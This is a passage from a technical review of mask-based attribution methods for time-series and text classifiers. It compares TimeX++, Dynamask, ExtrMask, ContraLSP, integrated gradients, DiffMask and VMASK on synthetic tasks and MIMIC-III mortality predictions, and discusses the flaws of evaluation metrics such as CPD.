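Whether TimePNS improves on TimeX++ depends on which TimeX++ scores one uses. TimePNS leads on all three datasets in the 2026 comparison. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues report that TimeX++ scored 0.89 on FreqShapes and beat the best rival by 10.33% on SeqComb-MV and 8.91% on LowVar. Those gains imply the approximate scores in the last row, which are higher than TimePNS's on every dataset. The two papers may have used different settings or trained different classifiers, so neither ranking is certain.

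AUR would again be misleading on SeqComb-MV. TimePNS has a higher AUPRC than TimeX (0.746 against 0.688) but a lower AUR (0.316 against 0.387), because it ranks the inputs better but assigns smaller values to the relevant ones.

The perturbation operator is a plausible explanation for Dynamask's low score on LowVar. If the operator inserts local averages, it smooths the noisy parts of the series, creating more of the low-variance stretches that the classifier detects. Masking the real low-variance stretch changes little, because its values are already close to their local average. Training can therefore favor a mask that keeps the noise and drops the signal. A test with a different operator would show how much of the low score comes from this choice.

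The scores also depend on the model being explained. Zheng and colleagues repeated some of these tests with a recurrent network and a convolutional network. TimeX had an AUPRC of 0.990 on FreqShapes and 0.130 on SeqComb-MV with one of these networks, and 0.749 and 0.702 with the other. A ranking of methods based on one Transformer may therefore not hold for other models.

*ShapeX* adds results from four newer artificial datasets, using a recurrent network. Integrated gradients had a higher AUPRC than Dynamask on all four (0.25 to 0.51, against 0.12 to 0.42). On two of them, MCC-E and MCC-H, it also beat TimeX and TimeX++, though ShapeX's own method did much better than any of these. Dynamask's AUR was below 0.04 on every dataset, so its masks were almost empty. They still contained some useful information, because Dynamask's AUPRC of 0.40 on MCC-E was higher than those of TimeX and TimeX++.

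### What a sound synthetic test needs

The answer key has to describe the model being explained. This is guaranteed when the model is a formula, but results on a formula reveal little about how a method copes with a trained network. With a trained network, the tester can check the key by changing only the inputs marked as irrelevant and confirming that the prediction stays the same. The State task would fail this check at a typical step in state 0. If several sets of inputs preserve the prediction, the tester should accept any of them when scoring sufficiency and treat necessity as a separate question.

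A test should also include masks that ignore the model, such as one that always keeps the feature that is most often relevant. If such a mask scores as well as the methods under test, the data should have a more even mix of answers. For mask generators, the control described earlier, training without the label term, serves the same purpose.

Some classes are defined by the absence of a pattern. If a classifier has to separate series with a spike from series without one, its evidence for "no spike" is the whole stretch where a spike could have been. *CENDRe* (2026) lists such absences separately in the answer key. It uses four families of artificial data with 27 variants in total, each containing 1,000 series of 400 steps. Some patterns are in the time domain and others in the frequency domain. One family varies the proportion of series with a confounder, a pattern that accompanies the class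 without defining it.

Even in a thorough design, the planted answers may not match what the network uses. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* builds each series from a fixed level, a repeating cycle of 24 steps and a planted driver that affects the future. The driver always averages zero over the input window, so the level gives no information about it. The answer key lists only the driver as relevant, so an explanation must leave out the cycle to count as faithful. But a forecasting network may use the cycle in the window to work out where the next one starts. A mask that marks the cycle would then be scored as wrong even though it is faithful to the network.

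A comparison should give all methods the same information about the number of relevant inputs and tune them on different series from those used for the final scores. Rerunning the older methods on the same trained network avoids relying on reprinted results. Testing several kinds of network would also show whether the methods' ranking depends on the kind of network.

AUPRC is the better choice for comparing methods whose scores have different scales, but it doesn't show how well a finished mask works, because a user sees a limited number of highlighted values. Precision among a fixed number of top-ranked inputs measures this. On the State task, for example, every method would select its top 200 inputs. Under the printed probabilities, 90% of the fixed mask's selections would be correct, and a new method should have to beat that figure.

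## Checking masks on hospital records, where the answer is unknown

Researchers don't know in advance which values in a hospital record a model's prediction depends on, so they test a mask indirectly. They replace the values the mask ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. If the prediction depended on those values, it should change a lot.

### Four measures of the same replacement

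The standard test uses 22,988 admissions from MIMIC-III and a mortality model, which is a recurrent network with one layer of 200 units. For each patient, the tester replaces the 20% of values ranked most important, or about 298 of 1,488. The replacement is either the feature's average over that patient's 48 hours or zero (the dataset mean).

Let $x$ be the original record, $x^-$ the record with the top values replaced, and $x^+$ the record with only the top values kept. Let $f_{\hat y}$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Enguehard compared methods on four measures:

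| Measure | Definition | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of patients with the same predicted class for $x^-$ as for $x$ | Lower |
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy between the predictions for $x^-$ and $x$ | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Average of $f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x^-)$ | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Average of $f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x^+)$ | Lower |

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's own original prediction, not with what happened to the patient.

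Suppose the model puts a patient's risk of death at 0.80. Replacing the top values lowers it to 0.60, and keeping only those values raises it to 0.85. The predicted class doesn't change, so this patient counts as an agreement. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05. If the original prediction is treated as the label "will die", replacing the top values raises the cross-entropy from −ln 0.80 = 0.22 to −ln 0.60 = 0.51.

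A negative sufficiency means the model is more confident when most of the record is replaced than when it sees the full record. The usual scoring treats this as better than 0, although a mask that reproduced the prediction exactly would score 0.

### How many predictions change

Liu and colleagues ran three mask methods and several older methods side by side:

| Method | Accuracy, time averages | Accuracy, zeros | Comprehensiveness, time averages | Comprehensiveness, zeros |
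|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.990 | 0.976 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| ExtrMask | 0.982 | 0.943 | 0.015 | 0.108 |
| ContraLSP | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.024 | 0.174 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.988 | 0.971 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| Occlusion | 0.988 | 0.971 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

Enguehard's earlier run gave nearly the same accuracies: 0.990 and 0.975 for Dynamask, and 0.981 and 0.943 for ExtrMask.

Replacing a fifth of each record with time averages changed the predicted class for 10 patients in 1,000 under Dynamask, 18 under ExtrMask and 20 under ContraLSP. The two-patient difference between ExtrMask and ContraLSP is no larger than the standard deviations over five runs. With zeros instead of time averages, the numbers are 24, 57 and 72. The 15-patient difference between ExtrMask and ContraLSP is smaller than ContraLSP's standard deviation of 20 patients in 1,000. Dynamask changed slightly fewer predictions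 than simple occlusion with either replacement.

Comprehensiveness separates the methods more clearly, because it also counts changes in confidence that don't change the predicted class. Replacing ContraLSP's top values with zeros lowered the model's confidence by 17 percentage points on average, while replacing Dynamask's lowered it by less than one.

One likely reason so few predictions change is that both replacements make a patient look more ordinary, and most ordinary patients survive. A prediction of survival is therefore unlikely to change, whichever values the mask selects.

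In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found this kind of imbalance on four datasets with two types of network. Replacement tests worked well for some classes and hardly at all for others. The replacements with the strongest overall effect often had the largest differences between classes. They argue that this probably happens because a classifier learns to associate a replacement value, such as zero, with one class.

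They propose subtracting half the difference between two classes' scores from their average. If a method scores a perfect 1 on one class and 0 on an equally large second class, its average of 0.5 looks acceptable, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. For the mortality model, reporting every measure separately for patients predicted to die and patients predicted to survive would be simpler.

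### The missing baseline

Neither Enguehard nor Liu and colleagues include a random choice of values in their tables, so a reader can't tell how many of the 10 or 20 changed predictions would also have changed after replacing 298 randomly chosen values.

Replacing only the top-ranked values can mislead, as Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) explain in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. A badly chosen replacement can push a record so far from the training data that the model's confidence collapses no matter which values are replaced, so even an explanation with a worthless ranking looks excellent.

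Their remedy is to run the test twice, once replacing the highest-ranked values first and once the lowest-ranked. If confidence falls equally fast both times, the ranking contains no useful information. If it falls faster when the lowest-ranked values go first, the method has the ranking backwards. They summarise the comparison in two numbers:

- The size of the gap between the two curves, with the most weight on the first few replacements.
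- Its consistency, which is the share of series with a gap in the right direction minus the share with a gap in the wrong direction. If 70% of series go the right way and 30% the wrong way, the consistency is 0.4.

Šimić, Veas and Sabol repeated this with 23 kinds of replacement, 12 attribution methods and five network architectures. No replacement or attribution method was best in every case. They therefore recommend ranking methods under several replacements and giving more weight to replacements that separate important from unimportant values well. The MIMIC-III comparisons used only two replacements and only the top-ranked values.

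### Masks tested on their own objective

A mask fitted using one kind of replacement value tends to do well in a test that uses a similar kind. For example, the original Dynamask experiment on MIMIC-III fitted each mask to maximise the cross-entropy after replacing values with a moving average. This average extended 48 hours in each direction, so on a 48-hour record it was in effect the patient's time average. The experiment then tested the masks by replacing the selected values with the time average and measuring the cross-entropy. The test therefore measured how well the optimisation had worked, which put methods with a different objective at a disadvantage.

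Like CGS-Mask, *ES-Mask* (Sun, Song and colleagues) searches for the strips whose replacement changes the prediction most, and its main test measures that same change. ES-Mask reached a cross-entropy of 0.088 and Dynamask 0.072, while four methods that don't optimise this change scored between 0.033 and 0.035. Some of that advantage may be real, but we can't tell how much from this test.

If a patient's lactate stays at a dangerous level for all 48 hours while the heart rate swings up and down, replacing values with the patient's averages over time changes the heart rate but not the lactate. A mask fitted this way will select heart rate, and a test that uses the same averages will confirm the choice even if the model relies mainly on lactate. Fitting and testing with zeros could favour lactate instead.

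ExtrMask's results partly fit this pattern. A penalty pulls its learned replacements towards zero, and its lead over Dynamask grows from 8 patients in 1,000 when the test inserts time averages to 33 with zeros. Some of that growth occurs because zeros remove more information for every method. ExtrMask also leads with time averages, which if anything favour Dynamask, so circularity doesn't explain its whole advantage.

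A fairer comparison would test all the masks with a replacement that none of them used during fitting, such as another randomly chosen patient's values at the same hour.

### Positive and negative effects that cancel

*TIMING* raises a different objection, about replacing many values at once. Some values push the model towards its prediction and others push against it. If a method correctly ranks both kinds highly, replacing them together can leave the prediction almost unchanged.

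Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.75. Value A raises this probability by 0.30, B lowers it by 0.25, and C and D each raise it by only 0.05. A good ranking puts A and B ahead of C and D.

| Values replaced | Probability at each step | Overall change | Sum of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.75, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| C, then D | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

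The standard test uses the overall change, so the poor ranking wins. The paper proposes the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which replaces values one after another and adds up the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

Here $F$ is the list of class probabilities and $x_k$ is the record after replacing the top $k$ values. With two classes, both probabilities change by the same amount, so the example's CPD scores are 1.10 for the good ranking and 0.20 for the poor one. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, replaces the lowest-ranked values first, and lower scores are better.

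On MIMIC-III with zeros as the replacement, the new measure nearly reverses the ranking of the leading methods:

| Method | Accuracy after replacing 20% (lower is better) | CPD over the first 50 values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
| ExtrMask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TimeX++ | 0.987 | 0.027 |

ContraLSP falls from first place to last, and integrated gradients scores about 26 times as high. The paper's method, a variant of integrated gradients that changes whole segments at a time, scores 0.366.

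A simpler experiment in the same paper uses the standard measure, so it is harder for defenders of masks to dismiss. Replacing the top 10% of values, ranked by the absolute size of their integrated-gradients scores, left an accuracy of 0.974. Ranking them by signed score, with the strongest supporting values first, lowered it to 0.855. ExtrMask reached 0.930 and ContraLSP 0.981. Signed integrated gradients, which needs no fitting, therefore changed 145 predictions in 1,000, compared with 70 for the best mask in that comparison. Masks probably beat integrated gradients in earlier tables largely because the signs were discarded.

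Integrated gradients also has a circular advantage here, because it measures importance relative to an all-zero input and the test inserts zeros. Its lead over ExtrMask shrinks but remains when the test inserts time averages instead. With 10% of values replaced, its CPD is 0.549 against ExtrMask's 0.305 with zeros (1.8 times as high) and 0.243 against 0.154 with averages (1.6 times as high). It also beats ExtrMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on the paper's five other real datasets, whether the test inserts zeros or averages.

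### The case for masks

The best reply is that a mask selects a set of values that work together, while CPD scores the order in which a method ranks them. ContraLSP's gates end up at or near 0 and 1, so many values may be tied for the highest score. In that case, the first 50 are an arbitrary sample of the set.

The paper's numbers support this explanation. Replacing ContraLSP's top 20% of values (about 307 in this version of the data) lowered the model's confidence by 0.127 on average. The individual steps must add up to at least the overall change, so CPD must have reached at least 2 × 0.127 = 0.25 by that point. After the first 100 values it was only 0.028, so almost all the effect came from values further down the list. ContraLSP's set matters to the model, but its top 50 values are not very informative by themselves. A fair version of the test would replace tied values as a group.

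CPD can also be high when the prediction ends up where it began. If four replacements take the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, back to 0.9, down to 0.7 and back to 0.9, the CPD is 1.6. A steady fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in four steps has a CPD of only 0.8, although it changes the prediction far more. *TIMING* acknowledges the related weakness that a method with signed scores could inflate its result by alternating positive and negative values.

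ExtrMask also does better than integrated gradients on the synthetic Switch-Feature task when judged against the known answer, but integrated gradients has the higher CPD (0.196 against 0.174). Replacement tests such as CPD check whether the model relies on the selected values, while known-answer tests compare those values with an answer that the model may not follow. Baer et al. (2025) also draw this distinction in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*

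These arguments justify using a mask to find a small set of values that supports a prediction, but they don't show that masks explain the mortality model better than gradients do. A user who wants to know which values counted for a prediction and which counted against it needs signed scores, which masks don't provide. Enguehard lists this as an inherent limitation of masks.

### What masks showed about the mortality model

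Enguehard also averaged ExtrMask's masks over all patients who the model predicted would die. Anion gap, bicarbonate, platelet count, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate had the highest average importance. But the masks varied widely between patients, so the average is a poor guide to any one patient's mask. Blood pressure, for example, may affect the prediction only when it is outside the normal range.

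The clearest pattern was that later hours mattered much more than earlier ones. Enguehard checked this by masking the first or last measurements directly. Masking early measurements hardly affected the predictions, while masking the last 12 turned every prediction of death into a prediction of survival. This test is stronger evidence than the average map because it compares early and late masking in the same model.

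It also suggests a baseline that the comparisons lack. If each of the 12 measurements covers all 31 features, they make up 372 values, a quarter of the record. A rule that always selects the last hours, regardless of the patient or the model, can therefore overturn every prediction of death with only slightly more values than the standard test allows. A mask method should have to beat that rule at the same number of values.

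The finding describes the network and how its data were prepared, and does not show that a patient's first day in intensive care has little bearing on survival. Recurrent networks tend to give more weight to recent inputs, and this one makes its prediction at the end of the 48 hours. Because the data carry old readings forward, masking the early hours removes very little information, while masking the last hours removes the latest reading of every variable.

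To learn about the disease, a researcher could train a new model on only the first 36 hours and compare its accuracy with that of the full model. If the new model predicted deaths nearly as well, the early hours would contain most of the useful information, even though the original network hardly uses them. This comparison would still show only what predicts death, so a doctor could not infer from it, or from any mask, that correcting a patient's bicarbonate level would improve the chance of survival.

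Agreement with medical knowledge is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Enguehard cites clinical studies to support most of the five features, though the studies of anion gap conflict. *TIMING* highlights lactate in patients who died and cites other studies to support that choice. Intensive-care staff record these measurements because they matter medically, so some medical literature will support almost any selection from the record.

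None of these MIMIC-III comparisons includes a test with doctors or nurses. Sun and colleagues describe their strip masks as easy to understand, but support this only with computed scores, such as the number of jumps in the mask. A useful trial would give clinicians some cases the model gets wrong and measure whether the mask helps them notice. It should also include a group that sees only the prediction and another that sees a mask of randomly chosen values, because a convincing mask could make people trust a wrong prediction more.

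## Masking tokens in a text classifier

A text classifier starts by turning each token into its number in a fixed vocabulary. If "good" is number 2,204, a mask value of 0.25 would turn it into number 551, which belongs to an unrelated word. The numbers are only labels, so multiplying them makes no sense. A token mask therefore works on the embeddings, and mixes the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$ with a replacement vector $b$:

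$$x'_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,b$$

The blend is the same as for time series, except that one mask value applies to the token's whole embedding vector. That vector has 768 values in BERT-base, a language model that researchers often adapt into classifiers. Berman, Merritt and colleagues point out in *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) that perturbing those values separately would reveal more about the parts of the embedding than about the token.

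### What replaces a masked word

The zero vector is the simplest replacement. Zero is the average in standardised clinical data, but it is not necessarily neutral among word embeddings. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that using it makes the strong assumption that a vector of zeros carries no information.

An average embedding, taken over the vocabulary or the training texts, may be close to zero. If 30,000 embeddings of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be about 1/173 as long as each one. But embeddings in trained models tend to share a common component, which remains in the average. An average over the training texts also gives more weight to frequent tokens, such as commas and "the".

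BERT's mask token marked most of the gaps that the model learned to fill during its original training, so the model treats it as a word to predict rather than as the absence of a word. If the token replaces "not" in "The film is not good", the model may process the sentence much like "The film is very good". *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that mask tokens have a considerable effect in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling gaps. With 50 extra mask tokens in the input, the gradients for these tokens were markedly larger than those for ordinary tokens.

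In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) mask tokens with the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length. They argue that a model learns to treat padding as uninformative because it appears regardless of the text's content. This works only if the model processes the padding during training. Standard software usually hides padding from the model, so the model learns nothing about the padding token's embedding.

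De Cao and colleagues instead learn the replacement for masked words, a single vector $b$ shared by the whole dataset. They train $b$ so that it can replace as many words as possible without changing the model's output.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared the zero vector and the mask token with three other ways to remove a word. The first deletes it from the text, the second stops the model from attending to it, and the third averages predictions over replacements that a language model suggests. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a smaller fall means the input is more like the training data.

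The mask token and attention masking did best. In one comparison, the zero vector reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did. Averaging over suggested words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, but this may have little to do with unfamiliar inputs. A suggested word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example by replacing "good" with "bad", and a correct classifier should then change its prediction.

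Hase and colleagues also explain why unfamiliar replacements are a problem. If a BERT model is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training. The model's prediction for this input then depends largely on the random starting weights and other training choices, and so does every explanation that uses the prediction.

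Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each text to the training data that keeps the label and only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This nearly removed the differences between the replacements. But the retraining produces a new model, so it cannot help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

### What half an embedding means

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista et al., 2025) found that large language models treat a point between two word embeddings as having a meaning distinct from that of either word. A mask of 0.5 on "good" may therefore act like a different word instead of a weaker "good".

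*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) shifted the embeddings of prompts so slightly that each one still decoded to its original token, yet the model's output changed. A mask value of 0.95 can likewise change the output even though the text looks the same.

Berman and colleagues favour the zero vector because scaling an embedding by 0.25 shortens it without changing its direction. "Apple" stays "apple", they argue, but with less influence. This depends on what the model does next. Many transformers, the type of network behind most language models, begin each layer with layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. That undoes any scaling:

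$$\mathrm{LN}(0.25\,x)=\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

If the mask scales the whole input to such a layer, the layer computes the same attention for a mask of 0.25 as for a mask of 1. The shorter vector contributes less when the model adds it to the layer's output, but much of the word's influence remains, and only a mask of exactly 0 removes the word completely.

### A review with a negation

A small artificial model shows how mixing affects the review "The film is not good". Each embedding has two values, one for positive feeling and one for negation. "Good" is (3, 0), "not" is (0, 1), and the other words are (0, 0). The model adds up the first values to get $S$ and the second values to get $N$, and gives the review a probability of being negative of

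$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-S(2N-1)}}$$

For the full review, $S=3$ and $N=1$, so $p=0.95$. The replacement is the zero vector. The table shows the results of masking one of the two words at a time and keeping the other.

| Mask value | "good" becomes | Negative, with "not" kept | "not" becomes | Negative, with "good" kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 0.82 | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 |
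| 1 | (3, 0) | 0.95 | (0, 1) | 0.95 |

A half-masked "good" acts like a milder compliment. If "not" is half-masked instead, it cancels the compliment and makes the review neutral, although no sentence made from these words is neutral in this way.

Under the preservation objective, the best mask minimizes a loss equal to an error plus 0.2 for each word kept. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction to the prediction on the masked text.

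| Words kept | Negative | Penalty | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| "good" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.72 | 2.92 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding "not" to the mask lowers the total from 2.92 to 0.40 if "good" is already in the mask, but raises it from 0.50 to 0.70 if "good" is absent. A search that starts with no words and adds one at a time would stop immediately, because either word alone makes the total worse.

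Gradient descent can find the pair, but at the usual starting point, with both masks at 0.5, the error has no gradient for "good" because the half-mixed "not" cancels any sentiment in the sentence. In the first step, only the penalty acts on "good", lowering its mask value. The same step raises the mask value for "not", and from then on the error gradient pushes the mask value for "good" up.

The best soft mask keeps "not" fully and "good" at 0.68, which also differs from the mask in the table. Its total is 0.36, because lowering the value for "good" reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Rounding 0.68 up recovers the right pair here, but with a heavier penalty the value could fall below 0.5.

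### Word pieces, special tokens and positions

Many classifiers split rare words into pieces. If "unwatchable" becomes "un", "watch" and "able", a mask that drops only the first piece leaves "watchable", which reverses the meaning. Brinner and Zarrieß give all pieces of a word the same mask value. The sparsity penalty should then count words, since a penalty per token would be three times as large for keeping "unwatchable" as for keeping "bad".

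BERT also adds a classification token at the start of each text and separator tokens between its parts. The classifier usually bases its prediction on the final state of the classification token, so it is safest to keep these tokens and not count them in the area. De Cao and colleagues included them and found that a sentiment classifier did not need them as inputs but relied heavily on their states in later layers. For tasks that combine a question with a document, Hase and colleagues never remove the question, because it determines how the model should process the document.

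BERT's input for each token is the sum of a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, which marks the part of the text the token belongs to. If only the word embedding is mixed, the input still shows that there is a word in fourth place. Replacing the whole sum with zeros hides the position too. Deleting "not" from the example review moves "good" from fifth to fourth place, and this shift could itself change the prediction. If a method keeps the positions, the model can still respond to the length of the text even when the mask hides every word.

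Attention masking avoids replacement vectors entirely. In each layer, a transformer computes a score $s_k$ for how relevant token $k$ is to another token, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A mask can multiply the terms behind these shares:

$$a_k=\frac{m_k\,e^{s_k}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

For three tokens with equal scores and masks of 1, 0.5 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Changing the second mask to 0 removes that token and leaves the others with 0.5 each. Ordinary software allows only masks of 0 and 1, but Marro and colleagues used fractions to study how models respond to part of a token. As they lowered the masks on four repetitions of "apple", the number of fruits that Llama 3 reported passed through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The same formula could serve as a soft mask for explaining classifications, though they did not use it that way, and it needs no in-between embeddings.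 A hidden token still has its own state, however, so a classifier that averages over all tokens would include it.

### Fitting a mask to one text

MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß's method, fits a new mask to each text. It combines the preservation and deletion objectives in one loss. Let $x'$ be the text under mask $m$, $x''$ the text under the opposite mask $1-m$, and $p_c$ the model's probability for the class that the mask should explain. The loss is

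$$-\log p_c(x')+\log p_c(x'')+\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\Big)^2-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i\log\rho_i$$

The first term keeps the class likely when only the selected words remain, and the second makes it unlikely when only the other words remain. The sparsity penalty is the square of the average mask value, so each additional selected word increases it more than the one before. The fiftieth selected word adds 99 times as much as the first.

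The last term encourages connected phrases. Each word has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\rho_i$, and its weight spreads to its neighbours:

$$m_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,e^{-(i-j)^2/\rho_i}\Big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

If "good" has a weight of 3 and a width of 2, and all other weights are 0, its mask value is 0.95. The words next to it get 0.86, and those two places away get 0.60. Distant words stay at 0.5 until the sparsity penalty makes their weights negative. The fit also adds random noise to the mixed embeddings and sets randomly chosen mask values to 0 or 1 at each step, which makes the mask less likely to depend on unusual, partly mixed inputs.

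Brinner and Zarrieß want the mask to highlight phrases because the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" precedes it. They argue that even when there is no "not", a reader needs the surrounding words to confirm its absence. That is a good reason to show readers the context, but the classifier may not use it. A classifier that ignores "not" would treat "not good" as praise, and smoothing could still highlight both words, so a user looking at the map would miss the fault. Refitting the mask with narrow widths, or replacing only "not", would reveal it.

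The method needs hundreds of passes through the model, and a single text can take two to three minutes with BERT-base. Hase and colleagues describe a related search that samples binary masks during fitting because their tests also use binary masks.

### DiffMask and the problem of hindsight

De Cao and colleagues distrust masks fitted to one text at a time because of what they call hindsight bias. The search can drop an input even if the model used it to make the prediction. In one of their examples, a model decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. It is right more than 99% of the time, so it must be counting both digits. When the answer is "more 8s", a search for the smallest input that gives the same answer keeps only one 8, because that digit is enough on its own.

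The same happened with a question-answering model. When asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, it correctly selected "Stanford University" from a passage. The smallest sufficient input was essentially the answer, without the question. That input is sufficient, but it does not show how the model found the answer in the full passage.

DiffMask, their method, trains small networks on many texts to predict which tokens the model can do without. It works as follows:

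1. Run the explained model on the full text and save the output and the state of every token at every layer.
2. At each layer, a network with one hidden layer takes a token's embedding and its state at that layer, and outputs a vote between 0 (drop) and 1 (keep).
3. Multiply each token's votes up to a chosen layer $\ell$ to get its mask value:

$$m_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell}v_i^{(k)}$$

4. Mix the embeddings with the learned replacement, run the explained model again and compare the two outputs.

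A single vote of 0 is enough to drop a token, so the mask can only shrink as $\ell$ increases. The layer at which a token is dropped shows the depth at which the states contain enough information to discard it. Small chances of dropping a token also add up across layers. BERT-base has 12 layers, which gives 13 votes including the one at the embeddings. If each vote keeps a token with probability 0.95, the token survives all 13 with probability 0.51.

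The votes need exact zeros, because even a tiny mask value can let information through. DiffMask draws them from hard concrete gates. The voting network outputs a number $\gamma$, and the gate combines it with a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\gamma}{\tau}\right),\qquad v=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,s(r-l)+l)\big)$$

The first step gives a value between 0 and 1, and a low temperature $\tau$ pushes it towards 0 or 1. The second stretches the range to $[l, r]$ and clips the result to $[0, 1]$. If $l$ is below 0 and $r$ is above 1, the vote can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. DiffMask uses $\tau=0.2$, $l=-0.2$ and $r=1$, so its votes can be exactly 0 but can only come close to 1. With $\gamma=0$, random numbers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 give votes of 0, 0.40 and 0.86.

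De Cao and colleagues' printed formula swaps $l$ and $r$ in the stretching step, so a high $\gamma$ would close the gate. The version above follows the standard form, which *ConSA* (2026) also uses to choose between types of attention in language models.

Since the randomness comes from $u$, gradients can pass through the gate to $\gamma$. The probability that a gate is open also has a simple formula:

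$$P(v>0)=\sigma\big(\gamma-\tau\log(-l/r)\big)=\sigma(\gamma+0.32)$$

DiffMask starts with $\gamma$ near 5, which opens each gate with probability 0.995, so a token has a 94% chance that all 13 of its gates are open. De Cao and colleagues found this essential because the networks have not yet learned which tokens to drop when training begins. After training, a token's importance is the probability that its mask value is above 0.

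### A limit in place of a sparsity weight

DiffMask minimises the number of tokens with a mask above 0, written $\mathcal{L}_0$, while keeping the output within a set distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$\min_{\phi,\,b}\;\sum_x\mathcal{L}_0(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\le\varepsilon\;\text{ for every }x$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the voting networks and $D$ for the divergence between the two outputs. Gradient descent cannot enforce such a limit directly, so DiffMask adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that changes during training:

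$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\phi,\,b}\;\sum_x\Big[\mathcal{L}_0(x)+\lambda\Big(D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)-\varepsilon\Big)\Big]$$

While the outputs move further than $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ rises and accuracy gets more weight. Once they are within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the networks can drop more tokens. In plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, an average divergence of 0.9 and a limit of 0.5 would raise $\lambda$ by 0.04. The user therefore sets a tolerance, which is easier to interpret than a sparsity weight. For sentiment, De Cao and colleagues allowed a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5. An almost certain prediction can then fall to a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

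The second formula is weaker than the first because its single $\lambda$ for the whole dataset limits only the average divergence, so individual texts can exceed the limit. For example, three texts with a divergence of 0.1 and one with 1.7 average 0.5, although the probability of the fourth text's predicted class may have fallen from nearly 1 to 0.18. Anyone who shows a DiffMask explanation for a particular text should check the divergence for that text.

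### What a shared network cures

The voting networks cannot adapt to a single text because they are shared across texts. At the embedding layer, a vote depends only on the token itself, so the network must treat a word the same way in every text. In the digit example, it cannot keep one 8 and drop another. Later states also contain information from the rest of the text, so votes based on them can be more selective.

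Sharing one learned replacement across thousands of texts also prevents it from encoding the answer to each of them. De Cao and colleagues tried fitting DiffMask to single examples, with a separate replacement for each, to find out which of a model's internal states matter. The fit masked every state at every layer, because the replacement had learned to encode what the model needed for that example. This is the text version of the copying loophole in ExtrMask.

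Hindsight can still affect DiffMask's masks from the upper layers. De Cao and colleagues criticise an earlier method because its mask network has access to layers later than the one under study. But the top layer's states already reflect the prediction, so DiffMask's votes there could also keep a few words that support a known answer. This objection applies less to its masks from lower layers.

A voting network may also detect from a token's state that the word is unimportant, even if no later part of the model uses that information. Making the network small reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Like the mask generators for time series, a shared network can learn the usual pattern and miss rare exceptions.

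### VMASK trains the classifier along with its mask

Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, put a mask layer between the embeddings and the rest of a classifier, and train both together. Their method, VMASK, learns the probability of keeping each word from its embedding. During training, it draws a mask $R$ that keeps a word or replaces it with zeros. The training maximises

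$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid R,x)\big]+\beta\,H(R\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $H$ is the entropy of the mask and $\beta$ sets its weight. The entropy term pulls every probability towards 0.5, like TimeX's prior at $r=0.5$, so VMASK's values are also best read as a ranking.

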